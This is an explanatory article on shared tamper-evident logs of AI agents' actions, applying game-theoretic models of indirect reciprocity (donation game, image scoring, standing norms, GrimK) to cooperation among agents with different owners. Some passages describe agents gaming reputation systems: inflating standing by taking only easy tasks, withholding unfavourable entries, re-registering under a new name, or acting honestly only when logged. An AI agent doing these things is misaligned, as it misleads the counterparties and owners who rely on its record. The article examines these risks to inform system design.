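# Shared tamper-evident histories and cooperation among AI agents

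## What a shared record of agents' actions is for

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts for a person or an organisation, for example by buying, booking, negotiating, or writing and running code. Agents with different owners increasingly deal with one another, often only once. A shared tamper-evident history is one proposed basis for trust between them. It is a common record of what each agent has done, designed so that anyone can detect whether an entry was later changed. The theory behind it comes mostly from game theory and evolutionary biology, where researchers studied why strangers help each other long before AI agents existed.

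Suppose a clinic's agent asks the purchasing agent of a hospital in another country how long a certain supplier takes to deliver. The hospital's agent has the figures. Checking and sending them would cost the hospital 1 unit and save the clinic 3. The two agents will never meet again, no contract binds them, and the sum is too small for a court. If the hospital's agent considers only this request, it refuses. If every agent reasons this way, they all go without help worth three times its cost.

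*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of the ERC-8004 agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, describes the general problem that agents from different organisations have to find one another, judge each other's reliability and do business without having dealt with each other before. A shared history is meant to get the hospital's agent to help after all, because its next partners can look up what it did.

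The *log* is the shared, append-only store of signed entries. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can produce and anyone can verify. A *record* is what others can see of one agent's past conduct when they decide how to treat it, and it may be much less than the log holds. "Tamper-evident" means that others can find out if someone changes or deletes an entry, whereas "tamper-proof" would mean that no one could do so. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes an architecture for agents that work across organisations, in which each organisation keeps its own log. Each entry consists of the requesting agent's identity, the model that acted, the time, the tool it called and a hash of the tool's arguments (a short fingerprint that stands in for the data). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead calls for a shared log that participants can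 check for alterations by a counterparty.

### The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call the hospital's choice a *donation game*. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself, or do nothing, in which case neither gains or loses. In the example, b = 3 and c = 1. Helping is called *cooperation* and refusing is called *defection*.

If each agent holds something the other needs, both are donor and recipient at once, and the donation game becomes a case of the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The payoffs are conventionally written T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S.

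| Agent's move | Partner's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Donation game | With b = 3, c = 1 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | R | b − c | 2 | 1 |
| cooperates | defects | S | −c | −1 | −l |
| defects | cooperates | T | b | 3 | 1 + g |
| defects | defects | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses a common simplification. Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P changes no player's preferences, and it leaves only two numbers to keep track of:

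g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

Here g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector, both in units of what mutual cooperation is worth. Theorists also require g < l + 1, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair more in total than one exploiting the other. In the donation game T − R = b − (b − c) = c, P − S = 0 − (−c) = c, and R − P = b − c. Therefore

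g = l = c/(b − c),

which is 1/2 for the hospital and the clinic.

The equality holds because a helper gives up c whether or not the partner helps too. In many dilemmas, g and l differ. If two agents each supply half of a dataset that is useless when incomplete, an agent gains little by withholding its half from a willing partner but wastes all its effort by supplying its half alone, so g is smaller than l. If one agent's check of a shared file is nearly enough for both, an agent gains more by skipping the check when its partner has already done it than when its partner has not, so g is larger than l. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) call the donation game a knife-edge case between these two and criticise earlier work for studying little else. The donation game is still the simplest place to start, but a result that holds when g = l may not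 hold after a small change in the payoffs.

### Equilibrium, stability and the weight of the future

A *strategy* is a rule for how to act in every situation an agent may face. A set of strategies, one for each agent, is an *equilibrium* if no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An equilibrium is *strict* if every such change makes the agent worse off. If agents play the donation game once and nobody will ever learn what they did, the only equilibrium is for every agent to refuse to donate.

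In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, when nearly everyone uses it, it earns more than any other strategy a few newcomers might try, so the newcomers die out. Something like natural selection can act on AI agents too, although they do not breed. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran a donation game among language-model agents, discarded the poorer half after each generation and let new agents draw on the survivors' strategies. They interpret this replacement as users leaving agents that do worse than their peers, or as providers changing the prompts or models of underperforming agents.

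How much an agent cares about its reputation depends on how many more interactions it expects. The *continuation probability* δ is the chance that an agent has another interaction after the present one. If δ stays constant, the agent can expect 1/(1 − δ) interactions, including the present one, which is two if δ is 0.5 and ten if δ is 0.9.

The oldest answer to the puzzle of cooperation is *direct reciprocity*, which means helping a partner because the same partner can repay or retaliate later. Whether it works depends on δ, the chance of meeting again. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each helps the other at every meeting until the other refuses, then never helps again. An agent that keeps helping earns b − c at each meeting, or (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that refuses at once earns b and then nothing. Helping is at least as good when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to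 δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough. The hospital and the clinic have no chance of meeting again, so direct reciprocity cannot make helping worthwhile for them.

### Reputation in place of repeated meetings

*Indirect reciprocity* is helping someone because third parties will see it and treat the helper better. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, a 2016 review, describes it as a two-step process in which A observes B helping C and then helps B. The biologist Robert Trivers raised the possibility in 1971, in the paper that introduced reciprocal altruism. The biologist Richard Alexander named it and argued in the 1980s that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity, in which everyone in a group continually reassesses everyone else. Alexander did not specify the mechanism precisely. In 1989 Robert Boyd and Peter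 Richerson tried a version in which A helps B, B helps C, and the favour returns to A around a closed loop. They found that it worked only for small, long-lasting loops.

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced the model that shaped the later literature. Each player has a public number, the *image score*, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player also has a threshold k and helps only recipients whose score is at least k, so players with a very low k help everyone and players with a very high k help no one. At the end of each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their earnings.

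One simulation started with 100 players with random thresholds, set b = 1 and c = 0.1, and drew 125 donor–recipient pairs per generation, so each player had 2.5 interactions on average. Players almost never met the same partner twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. After 166 generations, every player used the threshold k = 0, the most demanding of the cooperative strategies, which is to help anyone whose score is at least zero.

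The image score also includes a simple form of what later writers call a social norm or *judgement norm*, a rule that turns recorded actions into a verdict of good or bad. Under image scoring, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is. Wei and colleagues call this a first-order norm because the verdict depends only on the donor's action. Under second-order norms, it also depends on the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help someone with a bad reputation can be excused.

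### What it takes to know a stranger's score

In the first simulations every player knew every score. Nowak and Sigmund thought this unrealistic, so they let only about ten randomly chosen players watch each interaction. Over many generations, cooperative strategies then made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Ten observers are only a tenth of the largest population, so a defector there can usually find a partner who doesn't know about its defections.

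To make this exact, they reduced the score to two values, good or bad according to the donor's last action, and let q be the probability that a donor knows the score of a given partner. Donors who know nothing assume the best. The population contains *discriminators*, who help unless they know the partner to be bad, and *defectors*, who never help. In each round every player is a donor or a recipient with equal chance. A population of discriminators can then keep defectors out only if

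q > c/b.

A player who refuses to help saves c now. It loses b later, when it needs help, only if the next potential donor knows about the refusal, which happens with probability q. If qb is less than c, the threat of losing that help is too weak to deter refusal. Nowak and Sigmund pointed out that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals help relatives if their degree of relatedness exceeds c/b, with q taking the place of relatedness.

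People who quote this inequality often leave out its companion. The average number of rounds a player lives through, 1/(1 − δ), must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). And discriminators must already be common: their share of the population has to be above c(2 − δ)/(bδq), or defectors take over. For b = 3 and c = 1 the formulas give these values, with the last column worked out for an average of ten rounds (δ = 0.9):

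| Chance q of knowing the partner's score | Average rounds needed | Share of discriminators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 2 | 41% |
| 0.9 | more than 2.2 | 45% |
| 0.5 | more than 5 | 81% |
| 0.4 | more than 11 | out of reach |
| 1/3 or less | no number suffices | out of reach |

If every agent's actions are recorded in one log that any potential partner can read, knowledge of an agent's past no longer depends on who happened to be watching, and a population of a million agents is no harder to handle than a population of twenty. The log therefore seems to set q close to 1. People have no such record. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation*, object that models of indirect reciprocity assume that players can keep track of everyone's past, that this knowledge is public and that it is usually honest, whereas people in large groups rely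 on gossip, which may be biased or false. For AI agents, meeting the first two assumptions looks like an engineering task. Honesty is harder to ensure, since a log can preserve false entries as well as true ones.

The table also shows that a log would help most where q is low. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the required number of rounds by more than half, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 hardly matters. The last step matters more when b is only slightly larger than c. With b = 1.1 and c = 1, cooperation requires about 45 rounds on average at q = 0.95 and 21 at q = 1. Near-perfect information is therefore worth most for small favours whose benefit barely exceeds their cost, where lawsuits and contracts are also least practical.

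### Three open questions

A complete and public log does not guarantee stable cooperation. It sets q = 1, which satisfies Nowak and Sigmund's inequality in every donation game because b is larger than c. But the inequality compares discriminators only with defectors, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that theorists later found image scoring does not keep cooperation stable once players make errors. A log also cannot remove the uncooperative outcome. Universal defection is a strict equilibrium in the model of Clark and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues find that always defecting is evolutionarily stable under every judgement norm in their group game. At best, a log adds a cooperative outcome that agents would still have to reach and maintain.

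If every agent can see every action, it is unclear whether indirect reciprocity still differs from direct reciprocity. Alexander held that "indirect reciprocity is a consequence of direct reciprocity occurring in the presence of others", and an agent that cheats one partner would then face a population that can respond much as that partner would. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, recalculated one simple model and found that the two have exactly the same payoff matrix. The argument for keeping them separate is that different agents do the punishing. A cheated partner that refuses further help is responding to its own loss and protecting itself from another, whereas a stranger that refuses has lost nothing, and under image scoring its refusal lowers its own score. Whether the stranger still has a reason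 to refuse may depend on what others can see about the refusal in the log.

Even when the mathematics favours cooperation, a shared record leaves problems of manipulation, withholding and privacy unsolved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which treats reputation as a prediction from a verifiable history of past actions, warns that an agent can inflate its standing by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Its record would be misleading even though every entry was true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that a signed entry proves only that the signer committed itself to the claim, not that the action happened. An agent may also show its good entries and withhold the rest, or return under a new name with no history. Full disclosure would threaten privacy. If every request and answer in the hospital's case went into a public log, a rival supplier could work out from whom the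 hospital buys, how often and when it runs short.

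## Checking whether a fully public history can sustain cooperation

Before working on signatures or privacy, it is worth checking whether a complete, accurate log that every agent can read would be enough to make strangers help each other. The calculation is short, and it also shows when agents could cooperate without a log.

### The threshold when every action is visible

Suppose that in each round the agents pair off at random, and each can give up c so that its partner gains b. Every agent helps a partner with a clean record and refuses a partner that has ever refused to help an agent with a clean record.

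An agent that breaks this rule saves c in the current round, because its partner helps it anyway. From the next round on nobody helps it and it has no reason to help anyone, so it loses the b − c it would otherwise have earned in each of the δ/(1 − δ) further rounds it can expect. Breaking the rule therefore does not pay if c ≤ (b − c) · δ/(1 − δ), which is the same threshold as for two agents that keep meeting each other:

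δ ≥ c/b.

With a shared log, however, δ is the chance of another interaction with any agent, which is usually far higher than the chance of meeting the same partner again.

The number of agents does not appear in the formula. Wolitzky's survey of the game theory on this subject, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), makes the general point that if everyone sees every action, the patience that cooperation requires does not depend on population size. Wolitzky considers that level of visibility an extreme assumption for large groups, because nobody in a real community sees everything, but a shared log is an attempt to provide it.

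The threshold does depend on how often an agent needs help. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, each player is either donor or recipient in a given round, so a player with a good record gains only (b − c)/2 per round on average. The same calculation then gives δ ≥ 2c/(b + c), which is one half for b = 3 and c = 1 and matches the two rounds their formula requires under full information. If other agents ask an agent for help three times as often as it asks them, then in four rounds it gains 3 once and loses 1 three times. A good record is worth nothing to it at these payoffs, so no value of δ makes helping worthwhile. The hospital's agent could be in this position if it holds useful data and seldom needs any, and it would probably want payment instead of a reputation.

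### What agents can do with their own notes

An agent without a log can still keep notes on its own partners. If N agents pair off at random, an agent meets any particular partner in a given round with probability p = 1/(N − 1). After one interaction, the two may meet again in the next round, with probability δp. They may also miss each other once and meet in the round after that, with probability δ(1 − p) · δp, and so on. If the partner stays around, the chance that they ever meet again is

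δp/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

This number replaces δ in the threshold because only the cheated partner will retaliate. The table uses δ = 0.99, or 100 interactions on average, and c/b = 1/3.

| Number of agents | Chance of meeting the same partner again | With own notes only | With a shared log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.91 | helping pays | helping pays |
| 101 | 0.50 | helping pays | helping pays |
| 199 | 0.33 | borderline | helping pays |
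| 1,001 | 0.09 | helping does not pay | helping pays |
| 1,000,001 | 0.0001 | helping does not pay | helping pays |

The log restores the relevant probability to 0.99 in every row. At these payoffs, a group of a thousand agents needs the log to sustain cooperation, but a group of eleven can manage with private notes alone. Wolitzky's general rule is that private notes suffice if (1 − δ)N is small. This quantity is 0.11 in the first row and about 10 in the fourth.

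### Communities that punish without records

In theory, even a large community of strangers can cooperate with no log. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) studies players who never learn whom they are facing and see only what happens in their own meetings. Under a *contagion strategy*, each player cooperates until it sees anyone defect, then defects on everybody for good. A defector gains once, but its partner then defects on someone else, who does the same, until someone defects on the original defector.

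Contagion spreads quickly. An agent stays cooperative through a round only if it and its partner were both still cooperative, so the cooperative share of the population squares each round. By this estimate, a single defector among 1,000 agents leaves fewer than one in a thousand still cooperating after thirteen rounds. By defecting, an agent with δ = 0.99 would lose about 175 units of future benefit to save 1. This is why, as Wolitzky reports, contagion supports cooperation even if N is very large, as long as (1 − δ) log N is small.

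A weakness of these strategies is that an agent that has just seen the first defection may have reason to keep cooperating. Doing so slows the spread of defection and lets the agent keep earning from the many others that have not yet started defecting. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023), a set of lecture slides on this literature, gives Kandori's answer, which is that the loss l from cooperating with a defector must be large compared with g and with the number of players. In a big population, l has to be implausibly large, and in the donation game it cannot be raised separately because it always equals g.

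Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 with an amnesty. At the end of each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all go back to cooperating. Ellison set the cutoff so that an agent that has seen no defection is indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion. An agent that has seen one then prefers to defect, because the more players are already defecting, the less damage one more defector does. Ellison also showed that the random number isn't needed if the rounds are split into separate interleaved games, which makes the future count for less within each game. For example, rounds 1, 11 and 21 could belong to one game and rounds 2, 12 and 22 to another.

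The amnesty lets the scheme tolerate rare mistakes, but larger communities make more of them. A thousand agents that each fail once in a hundred rounds produce ten failures per round on average. Wolitzky notes that Ellison's result does not cover communities where the expected number of failures per round stays constant as the community grows.

Buying and selling creates a further difficulty. In Pei's example, a seller chooses high or low effort and a buyer chooses whether to trust. A buyer cheated by one seller still has good reason to trust the next, who is most likely still honest, so the contagion never starts. In 2019, Deb and González-Díaz solved this with an equilibrium in which buyers delay punishment until they can assume that many sellers have started cheating. Purchases by AI agents look more like this game than like the donation game, and thousands of independently built agents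 seem unlikely to agree on when to start punishing.

### A few agents that never cooperate

A few participants that always defect are the most damaging problem for communities without records. Ellison had already conceded that one "crazy" player would break contagion. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) assume that each player has a small fixed probability ε of being a bad type that never cooperates. Among AI agents, a bad type could be a faulty program or one whose owner wants it to take all it can.

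If players cannot recognise each other, cooperation disappears in a large enough population, however patient they are. According to Wolitzky's survey, this is because when a normal player decides to defect forever, the community looks exactly as it would with one more bad type. In a large population, one more or one fewer bad type is about equally likely, so the others' behaviour can hardly depend on the difference. The defector therefore escapes punishment. Every other normal player can reason the same way, so nearly everyone defects.

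If players do recognise and remember each other, they can rely on private notes, which work if (1 − δ)N is small. If it is large, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that average payoffs fall to the level of mutual defection. A player learns only one bit from each meeting, whether its partner cooperated, but needs a number of bits proportional to N to keep meaningful track of N individuals. News of a defection that spreads only through players' actions therefore travels too slowly to matter to the defector.

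Cooperation is possible again if partners can talk before they act. In the simplest scheme, each player keeps a blacklist of players it believes have defected on a normal player, shares the list with each partner and defects on everyone on it. Word of a defection then reaches the whole population in a number of rounds proportional to log N. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that this scheme is only approximately an equilibrium, because it breaks down in the unlikely case that very many players are bad. They needed a more complicated scheme to get an exact equilibrium. They also showed that the messages must be able to describe the individual reputations of a fixed fraction of the population.

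A shared log serves the same purpose as these blacklists and works immediately, but it has to describe individuals. Wolitzky shows that incentives vanish if (1 − δ)N is large compared with the number of bits the public signal carries per round, and that punishing everyone for a bad average works only if δ is extremely close to 1. A marketplace that published only the overall share of completed deals would give its agents almost no reason to complete their own.

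With individual records, agents that never help do limited harm. Suppose they make up a share ε of the population, and everyone can identify them and refuse them without penalty. A good record is then worth (1 − ε)(b − c) per round, and the threshold rises to c/(c + (1 − ε)(b − c)). With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.36 instead of 0.33.

### Is the community now one long-run partner?

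Full information can let patient agents sustain cooperation, but it does not guarantee that they will cooperate. These results rest on what economists call the *folk theorem*. In Wolitzky's version, if players see every action and are patient enough, nearly every feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure if all the others worked against it is an equilibrium. These outcomes include full cooperation, but also arrangements in which some agents help every time and others only every second time. The theorem does not predict which outcome agents will reach.

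Another position is that full information turns indirect reciprocity into direct reciprocity, because each agent in effect has a single partner, the community, that it meets every round. On this view, a separate theory of reputation adds nothing.

A model by Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) supports this position. In each round, two players meet and the rest of the population watches. Under direct reciprocity, a player judges a partner only by their own past meetings. Under indirect reciprocity, a player judges a partner by all of the partner's meetings. Each observer misreads an action with probability ε. If cooperating has cost c and gives the partner benefit b, direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation when the chance of meeting the same partner again is at least c/b. The threshold for indirect reciprocity is lower as long as ε is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third for b =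 3 and c = 1.

In their example, n = 50, b = 1.8 and c = 1. Direct reciprocity then requires a 56% chance of meeting the same partner again, while indirect reciprocity without misreadings requires only about 2.5%. In a population of fifty, however, a 2.5% chance of meeting a particular member again corresponds to a 56% chance of meeting anyone again. Both thresholds therefore equal c/b if direct reciprocity is measured by the chance of meeting the same partner again and indirect reciprocity by the chance of meeting anyone again. Schmid and colleagues also found that if some mixture of the two sources of information can sustain cooperation, then one of the two pure forms already can.

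Their simulations point the other way. A population of 50 players with b/c = 5 copied successful strategies and occasionally tried random new ones. Indirect reciprocity produced more cooperation when there were few rounds. With very many rounds, direct reciprocity did better, even when nobody misread an action, mainly because it could invade a population of defectors more easily. In their model, as under image scoring, every refusal counts against the player who refuses. A few cooperators among many defectors are constantly refusing defectors, so they look bad to each other and stop helping each other. This cannot happen under direct reciprocity, because two cooperators judge each other only by how they have treated each other. Frequent new strategies also reduced cooperation more under indirect reciprocity, where it dropped quickly at about one new strategy per generation. If the comparison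 carries over, indirect reciprocity would have difficulty sustaining cooperation among agents whose developers keep changing models and prompts.

Kandori has two results on full observability, and the community behaves like a single partner only in the easier one. In that result, a single defection makes everyone stop cooperating with everyone, so no agent has a reason to spare the offender, because no one else will cooperate anyway. No one would want this rule, since one faulty agent would shut down a market of thousands. In the harder result, only the offender is punished and innocent pairs keep cooperating. Kandori had to add some forgiveness to make that work, because innocent players might otherwise lose their incentive to follow the rule in a community full of offenders.

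Punishing only the offender works only if individual agents have an incentive to refuse it help. Suppose the log records that an agent refused to help but not whom it refused. An agent that refuses a known offender saves c, but it then looks like an offender itself and loses b − c in every later round. By the calculation at the start of the section, it does better to help whenever δ is above c/b. The offender therefore keeps receiving help, and the threat of refusal doesn't deter it. Raising δ makes this worse, because the agent then has more to lose by punishing.

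This problem does not arise within a pair, because the cheated partner remembers its own earlier conduct and so knows whether the other's defection was unprovoked or a response. A log can give a whole community this knowledge only if the entries contain it. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*. They proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in every two-player social dilemma, under direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity or any mixture of the two. In the donation game, strategies need only respond to what a partner last did. In other dilemmas, the strategies in their proof also have to respond to what was done to that partner in the same interaction.

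Schmid and colleagues found a strategy that works in the donation game with a record of actions alone. Players who use it help cooperators but refuse defectors only some of the time, at a rate that makes the expected damage to the refuser's reputation exactly equal to what the refuser saves by not helping. A player neither gains nor loses by departing from this strategy, which is a weak guarantee for a system that thousands of owners will try to exploit.

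So the claim that a public log turns indirect reciprocity into direct reciprocity is only partly right. The temptation to cheat is the same in both, and so is the threshold for cooperation, but agents are as willing to punish as they are under direct reciprocity only if the record distinguishes justified refusals from unjustified ones.

### Reaching the cooperative outcome, and having enough to lose

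Universal defection remains an equilibrium even with a perfect record. Schmid and colleagues find it at every parameter value in their model, whichever kind of reciprocity players can use. A log helps agents recognise cooperation once some of them have started. Bowles and Gintis use the phrase "missing choreographer" for whoever would get a population to settle on the good equilibrium. Wolitzky mentions the phrase, and knows of no work on whether settling on it is harder for large groups in repeated games. Agent platforms may be better placed than human societies to solve this problem, because an operator could publish the rule, build it into the default behaviour of new agents and admit nobody who rejects it.

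The threshold also requires an agent to expect at least b/(b − c) interactions, including the current one. This is 1.5 when help is worth three times its cost, and 11 when it is worth only a tenth more than its cost. An agent started for a single errand and then shut down has δ = 0, so a log of its conduct does not deter it from defecting. The same is true of a long-lived agent in a deal it knows will be its last, and of an agent that can drop its name and return with a clean record. The obvious remedy is to attach the record to something that lasts, such as the owner.

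### Dealings that the log misses

A log that covers only some interactions can still work if agents cannot tell which ones it covers. Wolitzky reports that it can be enough to observe a random sample of the players in each round, provided the sample is large enough relative to the population and to δ. A simple version is easy to calculate. If the log captures each interaction with probability s, and everyone permanently refuses an agent once it has a defection on record, defecting does not pay when

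s ≥ (c/(b − c)) · (1 − δ)/δ.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.99, this is about half a percent, or one interaction in 198. This is why private notes stopped working at 199 agents in the earlier table. With that many agents, the chance that an agent's next partner is the one it cheated is also one in 198.

However, agents often know when an interaction is not being logged, such as when they settle a side deal over another channel. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) models this case. A share u of interactions is public and always affects the donor's reputation. The rest are private and become known only with probability v. Donors know whether an interaction is public or private. The honest strategy helps good recipients in both, while the hypocritical strategy helps good recipients in public and nobody in private.

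A donor that refuses a good recipient in private saves c. With probability v the refusal comes to light, and the donor then goes without b per round until someone observes it helping again. Observers see any given interaction with probability w = u + (1 − u)v, so the wait is 1/w rounds on average. Honesty is therefore stable only if

b/c > w/v,

whereas hypocrisy is stable if b/c > w/u. The chance of discovery that honesty requires, for b/c = 3, is:

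| Share of public interactions | Private refusals that must come to light |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 5% |
| 50% | more than 20% |
| 90% | more than 31% |

The more of an agent's interactions the log covers, the harder it becomes to keep the agent honest in the rest. Frequent public interactions let an agent repair a damaged reputation quickly, so getting caught harms it less. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked 256 possible judgement norms and found that 9 can stabilise the honest strategy and 48 the hypocritical one. Universal defection was stable under all 256.

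This result assumes that a single observed good deed restores an agent's reputation. If agents instead permanently refused anyone with a private refusal on record, the half a percent from the earlier formula would be enough at δ = 0.99, regardless of how many interactions were public. A longer memory can therefore make up for poor coverage, but only if private refusals are sometimes revealed. If neither party will ever report a side deal, v is zero and a longer record does not help.

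## Deciding what each entry must record

Even when a log captures every interaction, its usefulness depends on what each entry records. The shortest useful entry gives an agent's name, the time and whether the agent helped. A log of such entries is an *actions-only record*, and it contains what theorists call first-order information. It takes little storage, is easy to read and is sufficient for image scoring, but image scoring fails once agents make mistakes.

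### How image scoring breaks down

In Nowak and Sigmund's simplified model, an agent's score is good or bad according to its last action as a donor. Suppose everyone can see every score, almost every agent is a discriminator, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Agents occasionally fail to help by mistake, so a few have bad scores. A discriminator that meets one of them refuses to help and saves 1, but its own score is then bad until its next turn as a donor. Before then, it can expect to need help δ/(2 − δ) = 0.82 times, so it loses about 2.45 in expected benefits by refusing.

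An agent that helps everyone, whatever their score, avoids this loss. These unconditional helpers earn more than discriminators and gradually replace them. As they spread, a bad score matters less because they ignore it. Once discriminators have fallen to 41% of the population, an agent with a bad score loses exactly the 1 unit it saved by refusing to help, so defectors earn as much as everyone else and can increase by chance. If they replace the unconditional helpers, any further fall in the share of discriminators gives defectors the advantage, and they take over. Nowak and Sigmund's formula also gives 41% as the share of discriminators needed to keep defectors out.

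In *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, an earlier version of their paper on simple records, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) trace the failure to the donor's incentives. The recipient's score has no effect on the donor's own, so a donor should help everyone if a good score is worth more than c and no one if it is worth less. Helping good partners and refusing bad ones is optimal only for a donor that is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing.

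### Standing and the leading eight

The obvious fix is to excuse *justified defection*, which means refusing to help a partner whose own record is bad. Under a simple *standing* norm, each agent starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing. A discriminator that refuses an offender therefore saves c and keeps its good standing, so it earns more than an unconditional helper.

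The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that work. They considered every norm under which an agent is either good or bad and the verdict depends on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. There are eight combinations of these, and so 2⁸ = 256 norms. As Clark and colleagues recount, only eight of the possibilities allow a high level of cooperation that is evolutionarily stable. These are the *leading eight*, and they agree on the following verdicts:

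| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Verdict if the donor helps | Verdict if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | bad |
| bad | good | good | bad |
| good | bad | varies | good |
| bad | bad | varies | varies |

Three of the verdicts can be either good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Under all eight, a bad agent regains good standing by helping a good one, and a good agent keeps its good standing when it refuses to help a bad one. Under image scoring, that refusal lowers the agent's standing, so image scoring is not one of the eight.

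Under *stern-judging*, one of the eight, agents also become bad by helping a bad recipient. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found that this norm emerged in an evolutionary model where selection acted on groups as well as individuals. Under the simple standing norm, by contrast, an agent that helps an offender stays good. If the log stores only facts and no verdicts, its readers can apply either norm, but those using different norms will disagree about who is good.

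Standing norms require much more information than image scoring. To decide whether a refusal was justified, a reader must know the refused party's standing at the time, which depends on the standing of that party's earlier partners, which depends in turn on their own earlier partners. Clark and colleagues think that many societies lack this information. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, note that earlier models allowed for donors who do not know others' reputations but overlooked that the observers judging the donors may lack the same information.

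A complete log removes much of this difficulty. A program can read the entries once, in chronological order, and update each agent's standing as it goes. But every verdict then depends on earlier ones, so one missing or false entry can change many later verdicts.

### What a list of actions can support

An actions-only record avoids the work of collecting context and exposes less of what agents do. How well it can support cooperation depends on g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l, the loss from cooperating with a defector.

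Let W be the future payoff that an agent loses when the log records a defection. With an actions-only record, W is the same whatever the partner did. An agent will cooperate with a cooperator only if W is greater than g, and it will refuse a defector only if W is less than l. To do both, it needs

g < W < l.

Economists call g < l *strategic complementarity*. It holds, for example, when two agents each supply half of a dataset that is useless when incomplete. When g > l, they call it *strategic substitutability*, as when one agent's check of a shared file is nearly enough for both. In the donation game g = l, so no value of W fits. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020) that if g ≥ l and the record contains only actions, universal defection is the only strict equilibrium.

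Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, got around this obstacle by not requiring a strict equilibrium. In his equilibrium, players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every point. Celiktemur (2011) explains the proof in the slides *Micro Theory Reading Group*. Each record has a target payoff between 0 and 1, and partners cooperate with a probability equal to that target. After each action, the target moves by just enough to cancel what the player gained or lost. This is possible if δ is at least as large as both g/(1 + g) and l/(1 + l). In the donation game, both thresholds equal c/b.

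With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, if an agent with a spotless record refuses to help once, the chance that its next partner helps it falls from 100% to about 94%. Over the nine further interactions it can expect, its damaged record reduces its payoff by exactly the 1 unit it saved by refusing.

Takahashi's equilibrium tolerates errors but, like Schmid and colleagues' strategy, gives agents no positive reason to follow it. If looking up a record reduces an agent's payoff even slightly, the agent is better off not looking. Celiktemur's slides also state that after a small share of players defect by mistake, cooperation recovers fully if g < l, dies out if g > l, and stays at the level the mistakes left it if g = l. In the donation game, where g = l, every such shock would therefore permanently lower cooperation.

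Agents may also read only a few entries from a long record. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) let each player see a random sample of k of the partner's past actions. They also assume that a small share of players follow fixed rules regardless of payoffs, as a badly built agent might.

If g > l, universal defection is the only outcome that survives in their model, however large k is. Defecting then gains the most against likely cooperators, so players with the fewest recorded defections face the most defection, and a player who always defects receives the most cooperation. If g < l, two sampled actions are enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate when they see no defections, defect some of the time when they see one, and defect when they see two or more. A single sampled action is enough only if g is at most 1. The few committed players also destroy equilibria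 like Takahashi's unless g equals l, so a slight change in the donation game's payoffs would undo them.

### A limit on recorded defections

The simplest strict rule for actions-only records is *GrimK*, which Clark and colleagues analyse in *Simple Records*. Each agent's record is the number of defections logged for it, starting at zero. Two agents cooperate if both have fewer than K, and otherwise both defect. A cooperative act counts as a defection with a small probability ε, because agents make mistakes and logs contain errors.

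When agents live long and errors are rare, GrimK can sustain cooperation if

g < l/(1 + l),

and the share of agents below the limit can then be at most l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, this maximum is 0.71. Two such agents meet in 0.71² of interactions, so only about half of all interactions are cooperative.

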